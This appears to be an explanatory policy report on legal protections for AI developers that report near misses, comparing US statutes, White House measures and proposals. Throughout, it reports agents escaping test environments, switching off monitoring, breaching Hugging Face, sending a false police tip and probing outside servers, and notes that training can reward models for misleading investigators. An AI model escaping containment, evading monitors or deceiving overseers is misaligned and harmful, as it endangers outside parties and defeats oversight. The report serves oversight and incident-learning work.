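By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most happened in May or June, before the attack on Hugging Face. So the evidence had existed for months, but OpenAI had either not looked for it or not thought it worth publishing.

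This is good evidence that one public incident can uncover many others, but it is less clear that the effect will last. A developer that finds many embarrassing events in its logs might improve its monitoring, but it might also keep fewer logs or define misbehaviour more narrowly, as some American hospitals seem to have narrowed their definitions of harm.

### What stayed inside the companies

All six cases in the first table involved a system or an organisation outside the company that ran the agent, so someone else could have noticed each event, even if nobody did. Hugging Face had its own records, the Philadelphia police had the tip, and Epoch could see what was happening to its website.

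A count of public cases will therefore overstate how often developers disclose problems. Suppose developers have ten incidents that affect outsiders and publish eight of them. They also have 200 near misses that leave no trace outside their companies, and publish two. Someone who studied only the incidents would think developers disclosed 80% of what went wrong, when they disclosed 10 out of 210, or about 5%.

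OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, and by mid-November it had told Bonta's office of more than 80 losses of control. If all 19 were among those, the public could read about fewer than a quarter of them. The counts may not be comparable, because OpenAI may have defined them differently and may have published more cases after October. Many of the unpublished cases could also be trivial. But OpenAI gave the larger figure to a law enforcement official who was investigating the company, and even that figure excludes near misses.

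For the developer that left its practice network connected all weekend, OpenAI's report in early October that its agents could switch off monitoring is therefore a better guide than the breach of Hugging Face. No victim will publish first, no journalist has heard about the incident, and the chance of exposure is probably far below the 20% at which OpenAI's choice over Hugging Face became easy. Outsiders were also unlikely to discover the monitoring problem, and California's attorney general was using it in court about six weeks after OpenAI reported it.

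## What protection have AI developers been offered for reporting?

California quoted OpenAI's own disclosures against it in court, so another developer might want a promise of protection before it reports a near miss. As of early December 2026, it would struggle to find one that clearly applied. The closest is a White House memo of 7 December, which tells federal agencies to make it safer for companies to volunteer information about cyber threats. The memo is meant mainly for companies that suffer attacks, and it does not bind state attorneys general or anyone else who might sue.

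### The task force's advice in November

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which had told AI developers in October that reporting was "not optional", met again on 12 November. Emil Michael reported progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). Separately, the group discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The legal protection under discussion was therefore for organisations that AI agents might attack, not for AI developers.

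The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, gives a fuller account of the advice in its newsletter, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity weaknesses and incidents in good faith. It argued that AI had made attacks so much more capable that existing security standards might be out of date. It also asked for clearer reporting rules with less duplication.

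Suppose criminals use an AI agent to get into an electricity company's billing system through a server that the company should have updated months ago. Staff cut off the agent's access before it does any damage, and the company tells a federal regulator. Under the task force's advice, the regulator would refrain from punishing the company for failing to update the server.

Neither the newsletter's account nor Constantin's supports reading the advice as an offer to AI developers, though some readers took it that way. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's blog, describes it as a way to get AI companies to disclose critical incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that the meeting produced no adopted rule or new legal protection for anyone.

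### The memo of 7 December

The White House turned the advice into an instruction less than four weeks later. *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) reports that agencies must "immediately review" their policies on cybersecurity weaknesses, incidents and reporting, then take whatever lawful steps are needed to encourage companies to share information with the government and one another.

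A memo from President Donald Trump gives agencies 12 months to encourage companies to report incidents they have no legal duty to disclose (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*). Agencies are also expected to propose ways of reducing the liability that reporting can bring. A company that reports still has to fix the problem, so an electricity company, for example, would have to update its server.

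The memo is partly insurance against Congress letting the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expire, according to The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026). It is a weak substitute because the 2015 Act gives companies a defence they can use in court, whereas the memo assigns tasks to agencies. The article, published a day after the memo, names no agency that had changed its rules, though a change that soon would have been surprising.

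### Would it cover an AI near miss?

Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, described the memo as a message to the owners and operators of critical infrastructure "and other sectors". That wording doesn't clearly exclude AI developers, but whether the memo helps them depends on what went wrong.

If outsiders try to steal a developer's model and fail, the developer is the target of a cyberattack, and the memo fits it as well as it would fit a bank. The practice network that stayed connected to the internet all weekend is a harder case. An open link is a security weakness, so the developer could argue that the memo covers it. But the danger was that the developer's own agent might attack someone else, and the White House seems to have had in mind companies worried about outside attacks. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police fits worst, because nobody's computer security failed.

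Even if the memo covers the open link, a federal agency may have no fine to waive. Waiving one also wouldn't prevent the lawsuits and lost business that worry the developer more than a fine.

Developers also face more scrutiny under the voluntary accord that some of them signed with the White House in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, reports that on 3 December the task force and company leaders agreed deadlines for four of its goals. One is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. An auditor who reads a developer's logs might well find the open link. Audits therefore make it riskier for a developer to stay silent, but they aren't a promise of better treatment if it reports the problem first.

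### Who can ignore the memo?

The president can tell executive agencies how to use their discretion, and they have plenty of it because they can't pursue every violation. He can't do the same for the other people a developer fears:

- **States.** California's attorney general enforces California law, which a president can't waive. When Trump wanted to stop states from regulating AI in December 2025, his executive order set up a team of federal lawyers to challenge their laws in court. The order couldn't cancel those laws by itself.
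- **Private plaintiffs.** People who sue a developer rely on statutes and on law made by judges. Christie's had immunity from federal prosecutors and still paid $256 million to its customers.
- **Foreign regulators.** A developer that tells an American agency about a serious incident may still owe the EU's AI Office a report, and the European Commission can fine it for not sending one.

Time is a problem even with federal agencies, which generally have five years to seek a civil fine. If a company reports a weakness in March 2027, an agency could in principle seek to fine it in 2031, long after the 12 months have ended and under a different president. A court might sympathise with a company that had relied on an agency's explicit written promise, but few lawyers would want their client to be the test case.

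Only a statute or a court can create an evidentiary privilege, so the memo can't do that either. A plaintiff could therefore request a report that the developer submitted because of the memo.

### Protection that already exists

Three federal statutes give stronger protection than the memo. Congress wrote all of them with cyberattacks in mind, and each would protect only part of what a developer might report.

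If an agent escaped a test through an unknown flaw in common software, the 2015 Act would probably protect its developer from liability for sharing the flaw. The Act would not protect the developer from a lawsuit over leaving the agent unsupervised for three days.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 goes further. Nobody can use a company's report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as evidence in a lawsuit, or demand documents the company created solely to prepare it. Federal and state regulators generally can't punish a company using information they got only from its report. These protections also cover voluntary reports, so they closely resemble the privilege Congress gave to hospitals, with some added protection from regulators.

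But the 2022 Act leaves out near misses. If a developer's agent broke into a hospital's computers, the developer might have a claim to protection for reporting it, although Congress was thinking of reports from the hospital. The claim would be much weaker if the developer's monitor had stopped the agent just before it got in.

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 offers the most promising protection for reports of near misses. It covers information that a company voluntarily gives the government about "actual, potential, or threatened" attacks on critical infrastructure, and about past operational problems. If the company acts in good faith and asks for protection, neither officials nor private plaintiffs can use the information directly in a civil case without the company's consent. They can still use the same facts if they get them from another source.

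A developer would have to show that its report concerned the security of critical infrastructure. That would be easy if its agent had nearly got into a power grid, but much harder if the agent had found an open link that led to no particular system. A proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, could make it easier. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the group wants the government to treat AI, including frontier models and data centres, as a critical sector in its own right, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity.

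The group bases its case for designation on AI's importance and vulnerability to attack, not on near-miss reporting. Designation also wouldn't settle the legal question, because the 2002 Act protects only particular kinds of information, not everything a critical company submits. Still, designation would give a developer's lawyer a better argument.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange, proposed in August 2026, would offer its members no safe harbour for reporting their findings. They would report to deadlines of four business days, 30 days and 90 days.

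Its backers answer the objection that companies won't report without protection by saying that companies already share threat information. Banks and the Frontier Model Forum's members do share it.

The reply is less convincing for near misses, because a developer that reports an open link is describing its own mistake, while a bank that warns others about a fake login page is describing what a criminal did. The developer's report may also show that nobody checked the network for three days. Even with ordinary threat information, most participants in the government's automated programme received it without sharing any of their own.

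Short deadlines make the lack of protection more serious. An engineer found the open link on a Monday, so if the four-day deadline applied, the developer would have to report by Friday, perhaps before it knew how long the link had been open or whether other tests had the same fault. OpenAI had to correct and add to its first statement about Hugging Face within a week. A plaintiff could present an honest early error as an attempt to mislead, so a developer's lawyers would probably limit the first report to the few facts they were sure of.

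An exchange could still work if its members valued what they received enough to accept that risk, or feared being thrown out. Nuclear operators report to their industry's institute with little legal protection. But they depend on it for insurance, and nothing comparable forces AI developers to join an exchange.

### Should a safe harbour come with a duty?

GovAI wants the state and EU reporting rules to cover near misses, and wants governments to pilot safe harbours alongside those rules. Under a purely voluntary scheme, the regulator has no penalty to reduce when a developer reports its open link. Once the law requires a report, the regulator can fine a developer that hides the link and spare one that reports it promptly.

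A regulator has two good reasons to start with a pilot. Nobody knows how many near misses developers have, so the regulator could easily set the reporting threshold too low and receive thousands of trivial reports. The evidence from other industries is also too mixed to settle how generous the protection should be. But a developer deciding whether to write a report would need a guarantee that it would stay protected after the pilot ended, because someone could try to use it against the developer five years later.

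The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation have proposed a voluntary federal hub for reports instead. With a hub, developers would at least know where to send a report, which isn't obvious when an incident might concern CISA, the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and several states. A hub would also be easier to set up than a legal duty. But it would depend on developers choosing to use it, and the government's cyber-threat programme isn't an encouraging precedent.

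Americans for Responsible Innovation has since proposed a related but compulsory measure, an October framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to build their next models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The government could learn more about what happens inside a developer this way, though the disclosures wouldn't necessarily include near misses.

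The Frontier Model Forum's main concern is that sharing information can itself increase a company's legal risk. For example, telling a rival about a flaw might trigger a duty to report it to a regulator within days. The Forum has a point, since such a rule would punish developers for talking to one another. GovAI's proposal could avoid this problem by counting the deadline from when a developer discovers a near miss. Developers would then have the same duty to report whether or not they had warned their rivals.

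### Bills in Congress

Only Congress could protect a developer from federal agencies, states and private plaintiffs at once. The bill its sponsor called "catch-it-early" would require reports of dangerous behaviour by AI models, which is the first half of GovAI's idea.

The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits in return for openness, though not for reporting near misses. It covers AI tools that professionals use, such as one that helps a doctor read scans. If the doctor relied on a mistake the tool made, the patient generally couldn't sue the developer, provided the developer had published documents explaining how the model works and where it fails. The developer would have to update these documents within 30 days of discovering a significant new kind of failure, and would lose its immunity if it missed the deadline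 or acted recklessly.

This is closer to the fair catch than anything the White House has offered. The developer makes a public claim within a fixed time and gets limited protection that a court would have to respect. But the protection covers harm to a professional's clients, so it would not protect a developer whose agent escaped from a test.

Any bill that limits lawsuits will meet opposition. EPIC, a privacy group, criticized another Senate proposal that would limit both big technology companies' liability and states' power to act against them. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* objects to the timing because companies are releasing AI systems quickly and threats to people's data are growing.

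EPIC's objection is strongest against broad immunity, which would protect a careless developer whether or not it reported anything. It is weaker against a rule that protects only the report. Under such a rule, someone harmed by an AI agent could still sue and use the developer's logs to prove the case, as an injured patient can still use medical records. But the rule would make some cases harder to win, because the developer's frank account of its own mistake is often the best evidence.

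Employees have a separate form of protection. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the public, and a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers nationwide. The engineer who found the open link might not qualify in California, because she closed it in ten minutes and it may no longer have been a serious danger. Both measures protect employees from retaliation by the developer, but neither protects the developer itself.

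### The safe harbour for outside researchers

In AI policy, "safe harbour" often means protection for outsiders who test AI companies' models, rather than for developers who report near misses. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in March 2024, asked companies to offer outside testers this protection. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

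Suppose a university researcher asks a chatbot how to make a poison, to test whether it will help. This breaks the company's terms of use, so the company might close her account, and she might also worry about being sued under anti-hacking laws. Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to promise not to sue researchers who worked in good faith and followed the company's rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts.

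A safe harbour for researchers protects them from the developer when all they have done wrong is break its terms of use. A developer reporting a near miss seeks protection from governments, plaintiffs and customers. A company can protect researchers immediately by changing its own policies, but it can't grant itself protection from outside parties.

The government has given researchers only partial help. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but that policy may not cover testing a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt AI research from a copyright law against bypassing digital locks. The Copyright Office had advised that researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control of their platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. More recently,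 the Center for Cybersecurity Policy publicised a call for the White House task force to protect good-faith research.

Protecting researchers could still affect what developers report. Constantin notes that in some of this year's cases, AI companies disclosed breakouts only after independent researchers had found them. If more researchers could look without fear, developers would have more reason to report first. Such protection would help little with the open link, though, because an outsider testing a public chatbot can't see a company's private test network.

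### What each offer is worth

| Offer | Who would be protected | From what | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force's advice, November 2026 | Companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks | Federal regulators, for at least 12 months | None |
| White House memo, December 2026 | Companies that volunteer information about cyber threats | Federal regulators, if agencies change their policies | Instruction to federal agencies only |
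| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Companies that share technical details of threats | Lawsuits over the sharing | Statute, due to expire on 11 December 2026 |
| Cyber incident reporting act of 2022 | Companies that report actual cyber incidents to CISA | Use of the report in court or by regulators | Statute, but it excludes near misses |
| Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | Companies that volunteer information about critical infrastructure | Direct use of the information in civil cases | Statute; doubtful for most AI near misses |
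| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Nobody | Nothing | Proposal |
| GovAI's pilot | Developers that report near misses | Some or all of the penalty | Proposal |
| RISE Act | Developers that publish their models' failings | Some lawsuits over professional use | Bill |
| Researchers' safe harbour | Outsiders who test models | Lawsuits and account bans by developers | Depends on each developer's promise |

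## What terms would a safe harbour for AI near misses need?

None of the existing offers clearly protects the developer with the open link, so legislators would have to write new protection. The most valuable term is probably an evidentiary privilege that keeps the developer's report out of court. The privilege would do little unless a developer that hid a near miss risked being found out. Most of the other terms are meant to prevent developers from abusing the privilege.

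Nobody has tried this combination in AI. The deadlines and amounts suggested below are guesses, and a legislature should expect to revise them.

### Which near misses should count?

The three federal agencies' October definition covers any event with a "reasonably foreseeable" risk of becoming a control incident, which could produce a huge number of reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate from healthcare that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as events that cause harm. At that rate, a developer with ten harmful events a year could have 3,000 near misses, and other developers would learn nothing from most of them.

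A law could instead list the events that count. Two descriptions would probably catch the most serious ones:

- An agent tried to do something outside its limits, and only one safeguard, or luck, stopped it.
- A barrier that should have contained the agent was missing or switched off while the agent ran.

The open link fits the second description. A mislabelled test file fits neither.

Companies can exploit gaps in a list of reportable events. Some states used to exempt encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and Kesari found that companies didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in the states that closed the loophole.

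But vague wording gives companies even more room. When US rules were unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that faults found by investigators affected safety. One later recalled cars for those same faults.

A list that the custodian can revise every year seems better. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that financial regulators keep adjusting their thresholds for reporting suspicious payments instead of fixing them in legislation. Developers could still volunteer unlisted near misses and get the same privilege.

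### When should the clock start?

Hoefer distinguishes three dates: when an event happens, when the company detects it and when the company tells someone. The reporting deadline should run from detection. A deadline that ran from the event would exclude most of what developers found in 2026, because they found it by searching old records.

If the time to report ran only from discovery, a developer that never read its logs would never face a deadline. To prevent this, the law could give developers 30 days after each test to review the logs. The time to report would start when the developer found the near miss or when the 30 days ran out, whichever came first. Similarly, the ten days pilots have to report can run from when they should have known about an incident.

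*Designing Incident Reporting Systems* suggests reporting severe AI incidents in stages, which would also suit near misses. The developer could send a short notice within 72 hours and a full report within 30 days. The law would also have to state that an honest correction isn't evidence of deception.

A developer that reports only after a journalist or investigator has contacted it should get a smaller reduction in any fine, or none. It should still get the privilege, because other developers can learn as much from a late report as from an early one.

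### Who should receive the reports?

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, once clipped the corner of restricted airspace in California. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction to "remain clear", so he thought the controller had cleared him to enter. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he explains that he told NASA because it had no power to punish him and no interest in assigning blame.

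Accascina thinks the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange lacks an equivalent. A working group of an industry alliance drafted the proposal, and the Linux Foundation published it. The exchange would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers".

The Frontier Model Forum already runs an information exchange between developers, but it may be too narrow. Its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (Future of Life Institute, 2025). An incident in which a monitor stopped an agent just before it logged in to someone else's server doesn't obviously fit any of these categories. Ansari also argues that companies that set their own rules can't provide the independent authority needed to check them.

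In the United States, NIST is the obvious public body to receive reports, because it writes standards and can't fine anyone. The October practices already invite developers to share near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls. After the government's restrictions on Anthropic in June, developers might trust NIST as little as pilots trusted the FAA. A new office with its own statute and budget would be a safer choice, but it would take longer to set up.

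A custodian without powers can't make anyone act on a warning, as the collision near Washington showed. But it could pass de-identified warnings to regulators and publish a list of the recommendations they hadn't acted on. GovAI wants independent investigations of the most serious near misses. The NTSB, which has no regulatory power, is a possible model. It lets companies take part in its investigations, and the chance to learn what happened gives them a reason to cooperate.

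Any custodian should give the developer a date-stamped receipt, as NASA does for pilots. The developer could then prove that it had reported an event without showing anyone the report.

### What should the law protect the report from?

| Protection | What the developer with the open link would gain | What it would still face |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced agency fines | No extra punishment if the link broke a rule | Repayment of whatever it saved by breaking the rule |
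| Evidentiary privilege | Plaintiffs couldn't obtain or use its report | Plaintiffs could use its logs, emails, network settings and staff testimony |
| Public-records exemption | Rivals and journalists couldn't get the report from the government | The custodian could publish the lesson without its name |
| Antitrust protection | It could discuss the fault with competitors | Ordinary antitrust law on prices, customers and release dates |

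The privilege will probably matter most. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't demand the reports in a lawsuit. The figure is based on what individual doctors said they would do, so it is only a rough guide to how a company would behave.

Hospitals' disputes over their own privilege show that the law must define the limits of a privilege for AI near-miss reports before anyone writes one. The privilege should cover the report and any analysis written solely for the custodian. It should never cover logs, because a developer could then send its whole archive to the custodian and claim that all of it was secret.

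Antitrust protection also needs a limit. It should let two developers compare network settings, but they should need separate approval to agree to delay their next models until both have fixed the fault. They might be acting responsibly, but customers could reasonably suspect them of agreeing not to compete.

### Would protection excuse carelessness or shut out victims?

Many of this year's failures look careless. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, attributes them to developers' faulty test environments rather than to models outsmarting people, and argues that years-old security standards would have prevented them. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. A safe harbour that forgave the conduct as well as protecting the report could make both problems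 worse.

Suppose the developer reports its open link in March and promises to install an automatic check, but never does. In May an agent gets out through a similar link and wipes a dental clinic's appointment records. The clinic can sue and use the logs, the network settings and the engineers' testimony as evidence, but not the March report.

The clinic has still lost the March report, its best proof that the developer already knew about the fault. The law could deal with this by leaving one page of the report outside the privilege. That page would state the fault, the promised repair and its deadline. The custodian would keep it sealed unless someone sued over actual harm. The clinic could then prove that the developer knew in March and did nothing, without reading the engineers' frank account of how the mistake happened.

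Developers would want to keep that page vague, so the custodian should withhold the final receipt until the page describes the fault clearly.

Without a privilege, there might have been no March report for the clinic to request. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites research suggesting that companies afraid of lawsuits sometimes keep fewer records. But some developers would have written a candid report anyway, and in those cases the privilege takes evidence away from victims.

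Congress could compensate for this by strengthening victims' claims in other ways. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Congress could pass a bill like that together with a privilege for near-miss reports, which might answer the charge that the privilege is a favour to the industry.

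### What should cost a developer its protection?

The usual exclusions are actual harm, recklessness, repeated violations and concealment. Pilots and polluters who fall under one of them generally lose the whole benefit of reporting. For AI near misses, it would be better if only concealment took away a developer's privilege, and the other three took away only the reduction in fines.

Repeated near misses show why. A second open link within a year is more informative than the first, because it shows that the repair didn't work. If reporting the second link would strip the developer of all its protection, the developer would have a strong reason to hide the link. If it would lose only the reduction in fines, it might still report. A careless developer could keep reporting the same fault under this rule, but it would pay the full fine each time, and the unsealed page would be available to anyone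 it eventually harmed.

A safe harbour needs to define recklessness narrowly, for example as continuing a test after learning that a barrier has failed. Almost all near misses involve some ordinary carelessness, so a safe harbour that excluded carelessness would cover almost none of them.

When someone has suffered harm, the event is no longer a near miss, and the developer would have to follow the ordinary reporting laws and answer to the victim. But if the developer honestly reported a near miss and discovered the harm two weeks later, it should keep the privilege for what it had already written. Otherwise developers would wait to report until they were certain that nobody had been hurt.

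Concealment would include deleting logs, changing dates and leaving out known facts. A receipt should also cover only the events the report describes, so that a developer couldn't report a minor near miss to gain protection for a worse one.

### What should the developer do in return?

A developer that wants protection should have to preserve the evidence, warn anyone at risk and fix the fault. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists practices for all three, including checking containment before agents resume work. These practices are voluntary, but a legislature could make them a condition of the safe harbour.

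A developer's lawyers would like the duty to preserve evidence least, because plaintiffs can use logs against the developer. GovAI wants governments to specify what data frontier developers must keep. If every developer had to keep the same logs for the same length of time, none could reduce its legal risk by keeping fewer logs.

The duty to warn conflicts with confidentiality. If an agent was about to log in to a company's server using a weak password, the company needs to know straight away, but it might then tell the press. The developer should have to warn the company anyway, because a developer shouldn't be able to protect its reputation by leaving someone else exposed.

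Fixing the fault could be the most burdensome duty if it means pausing tests for a week or more. A developer racing to release a model might stay silent to avoid the delay. The pause should therefore apply only to tests that share the fault and end as soon as an independent reviewer confirms the repair.

### Who should decide what to publish?

Accascina wants reports to stay confidential but their lessons to be published. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it wouldn't decide alone whether publication was safe. Any exception would be narrow, documented, open to review and time-limited.

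He argues that people build AI wherever they have models and computers, so they won't all belong to the same club. If only members learn about a fault, outsiders will repeat it, and their agents could cause trouble for the members too.

A lesson about how an agent escaped could also help someone who wants another agent to do the same. Security researchers face this problem with software flaws, so they usually tell the software's maker first and publish after it has had time to fix them. The custodian could alert developers privately and publish the lesson a few months later.

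The safe harbour would also need a standard form for reports. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that no standards yet exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents. Without standards, the custodian might not notice that three developers had described the same fault in different words.

### Can a report stay anonymous among six developers?

An AI custodian would find it harder to keep a developer anonymous than NASA does a pilot, because there are thousands of flight crews and far fewer AI companies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists only six signatories to the September accord. The number of developers may be smaller still, since one signatory, Nvidia, is mainly a chipmaker.

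If the custodian publishes a lesson without a name, a reader picking one of the six at random has a one in six chance of being right. If the lesson mentions a weekend-long hacking test, and only three of the six run such tests, the chance rises to one in three. The lesson is meant for competitors, who are also the best at guessing its source. If it adds that the model was still in training, a competitor that follows its rivals' release schedules might be certain.

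The custodian could wait until several developers had reported similar faults, then publish one combined lesson. This would work well for common mistakes, but the custodian might wait years for enough reports of a rare one, and it should publish urgent lessons immediately.

Leaving out technical details is another option, but it would make the lesson less useful. For example, "Check your network settings" is safe to publish but too vague to teach anyone anything. "Check whether your software-download server can forward other traffic" is much more useful, but a rival could learn something from it about how the developer builds its tests.

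A third option is to let more organisations report, including testing firms, cloud providers and businesses that run agents. A reporter would be harder to identify among a hundred organisations than among six, unless the event could only have happened at a company training a frontier model. Matias and Zhang recommend covering the whole supply chain, but their reason is that a developer can't see what happens to a model that other people have downloaded.

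All three would help a little, but legislators should assume that readers will sometimes correctly guess whose report it is, so the privilege must hold even when everyone in the industry knows who filed it. No law can stop a bank from guessing too and choosing another supplier, so reporting will still have some commercial cost whatever the custodian does.

### How would anyone else find out?

In a comment under Accascina's article, a reader named Justin Philip Flores raised what may be the most serious objection to copying aviation. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not the pilot reports anything, but a body that relies on AI developers to volunteer evidence has no such independent view. Accascina called this a very good point and replied only that a common record would be better than none.

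A better reply is to make discovery more likely at the same time as offering protection. Four measures could help:

- **Audits.** Outside auditors could read a sample of test logs and report any near miss for which the developer had no receipt. Developers would normally choose and pay their auditors, so the custodian might assign them instead.
- **Log retention.** An auditor who arrives in June can't find a near miss from March if the developer deleted its logs in April.
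- **Protection for employees.** The engineer who found the open link should be able to tell the custodian herself without losing her job. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, and unions help to run some of them. AI companies have almost no unions, so a statute would have to supply the protection.
- **Traceable agents.** If an agent's requests carried its operator's digital signature, a company that received one could tell where it came from. Hugging Face could have identified OpenAI's agents at once.

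Flores gives an example of how hard tracing can be today. A cloud company's firewall caught an escape by ROME, an agent that Alibaba was training. The training team assumed it was an ordinary security problem, and identified its own agent only after matching the firewall's timestamps with its training records.

Ansari rates digital signatures as one of the more robust tools because they work even when the company running an agent doesn't cooperate. Countries could also check one another's signatures if they agreed on which keys to trust. But an agent that got out through an unexpected route might send unsigned requests. Signatures also wouldn't reveal the open link, because no request went out.

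Discovering a near miss like that depends mostly on audits and employees. Suppose auditors read 10% of test runs and notice half of the near misses in them, which gives a 5% chance of discovery. If there is also an independent 10% chance that an employee speaks up, the combined chance is 14.5%.

With the invented costs used earlier (40 from reporting and 200 from exposure after hiding), an unprotected developer reports only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. Protection worth 25 cuts the cost of reporting to 15, which lowers that threshold to 7.5%. A 10% chance that an employee speaks up and a 5% chance of discovery by audit combine to 14.5%, so the developer reports only if it is protected. The chance from employees would be enough on its own to make a protected developer report, but the chance from audits would not.

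Auditors could cover far more than 10% by using AI to read the logs, as Anthropic did with its own. But Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, can give them an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. So human auditors would still have to check some of the logs.

### How far does one regulator's promise reach?

Suppose the 40 that reporting costs the developer is made up of 3 in federal fines, 4 in state fines, 3 in European fines, 18 in lawsuits and 12 in lost business. Staying silent costs it 20 on average.

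| Protection on offer | Remaining cost of reporting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | Silence |
| Federal agencies waive their fines | 37 | Silence |
| All regulators, American and European, waive their fines | 30 | Silence |
| A privilege in court, but no waivers | 22 | Silence |
| A privilege in court, and federal agencies waive their fines | 19 | Report |

These figures are invented, and they overstate the privilege's effect by counting every lawsuit as prevented, even though plaintiffs could still use the logs. But they show why a promise from one regulator, or even from all of them, may achieve very little. They also suggest that a developer might report before every government had agreed to protect it.

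One act of Congress could create the privilege, waive federal fines and stop state regulators from using the report. If Congress doesn't act, the states could pass matching protections. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that California's law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, so those states might copy a privilege too. A state privilege would be weaker than a federal one, because a federal court hearing a claim under federal law wouldn't have to respect it.

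Europe is harder because an American statute can't stop the European Commission from asking a developer for documents about a model sold in the EU. The US and the EU could agree to respect each other's privileges, but that might take years, and until then a developer's lawyers would have to plan for the risk.

Governments could at least agree on one form and one place to send it. At least 22 US agencies have adopted 45 or more separate requirements for reporting cyber incidents. By contrast, the Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each one to the right agency. An AI custodian could do the same, but it would have to send reports only to governments that had accepted the same limits on using them, because others could use the reports against the developer.

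### Should reporting be voluntary or compulsory?

Most near-miss systems are voluntary, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* finds a consensus that people who report their own near misses shouldn't be punished. A voluntary system is quicker to set up, and developers may write more candidly when they have chosen to take part. But unwilling companies can stay out, and most American railways never joined their industry's voluntary system.

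Compulsory reporting can produce far more reports. By one estimate, manufacturers send about 90% of the reports in the main US database of problems with drugs and medical devices because the law requires it. Compulsory reporting may also make companies more careful. Kesari found that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. But these systems cover events that outsiders may notice. Hospitals often ignored legal duties to report even when patients had suffered harm, and AI developers would find it even easier to ignore a duty to report near misses, which outsiders are less likely to notice.

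Legislators could also combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, made an early case for combining different kinds of reporting. It would be sensible to require reports of near misses on the short list, accept voluntary reports of all others, and give both the same privilege.

The receipt would let a regulator enforce the duty without reading anyone's report. Suppose an auditor finds the open link in June. The regulator asks the developer for a receipt, and the custodian confirms whether it covers that event. If it does, the developer has met its duty to report. If the developer has no receipt, the regulator can fine it for not reporting.

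Kolt and colleagues suggest another incentive for developers to take part. Each would pay a bond when it joined and get the money back in stages if it participated in good faith. For example, a developer might pay $50 million and recover $10 million a year for five years. This could work without a new legal duty, but someone would have to judge good faith. That would be difficult when a developer had reported nothing, because it might have avoided near misses or failed to report them.

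A narrow duty to report seems better than a purely voluntary scheme, mainly because it lets the regulator punish a developer that hides a near miss. The duty should not start until auditors are in place, because before then only honest developers would comply.

### One near miss, from the alert to the published lesson

Suppose Congress has adopted all these terms. On a Friday evening, a developer starts a weekend test of an agent's hacking skills on a practice network that has an open link to the internet. On Saturday night, the agent finds the link and writes a command to log in to a small software company's server. A monitor stops the agent one second before the command runs and sends an alert, but nobody reads the alert until Monday at 9 a.m.

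The near miss is on the list because a single safeguard stopped the agent. The developer must send its first notice by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

| When | What the developer does | How it could lose protection |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Closes the link, saves the logs and pauses other tests on the same network | It restarts the test knowing that the link is open (reckless, so full fines), or deletes the logs (concealment, so no privilege either) |
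| Tuesday | Warns the software company that its login page has a weakness | It says nothing, to avoid publicity, and fails a condition of the safe harbour |
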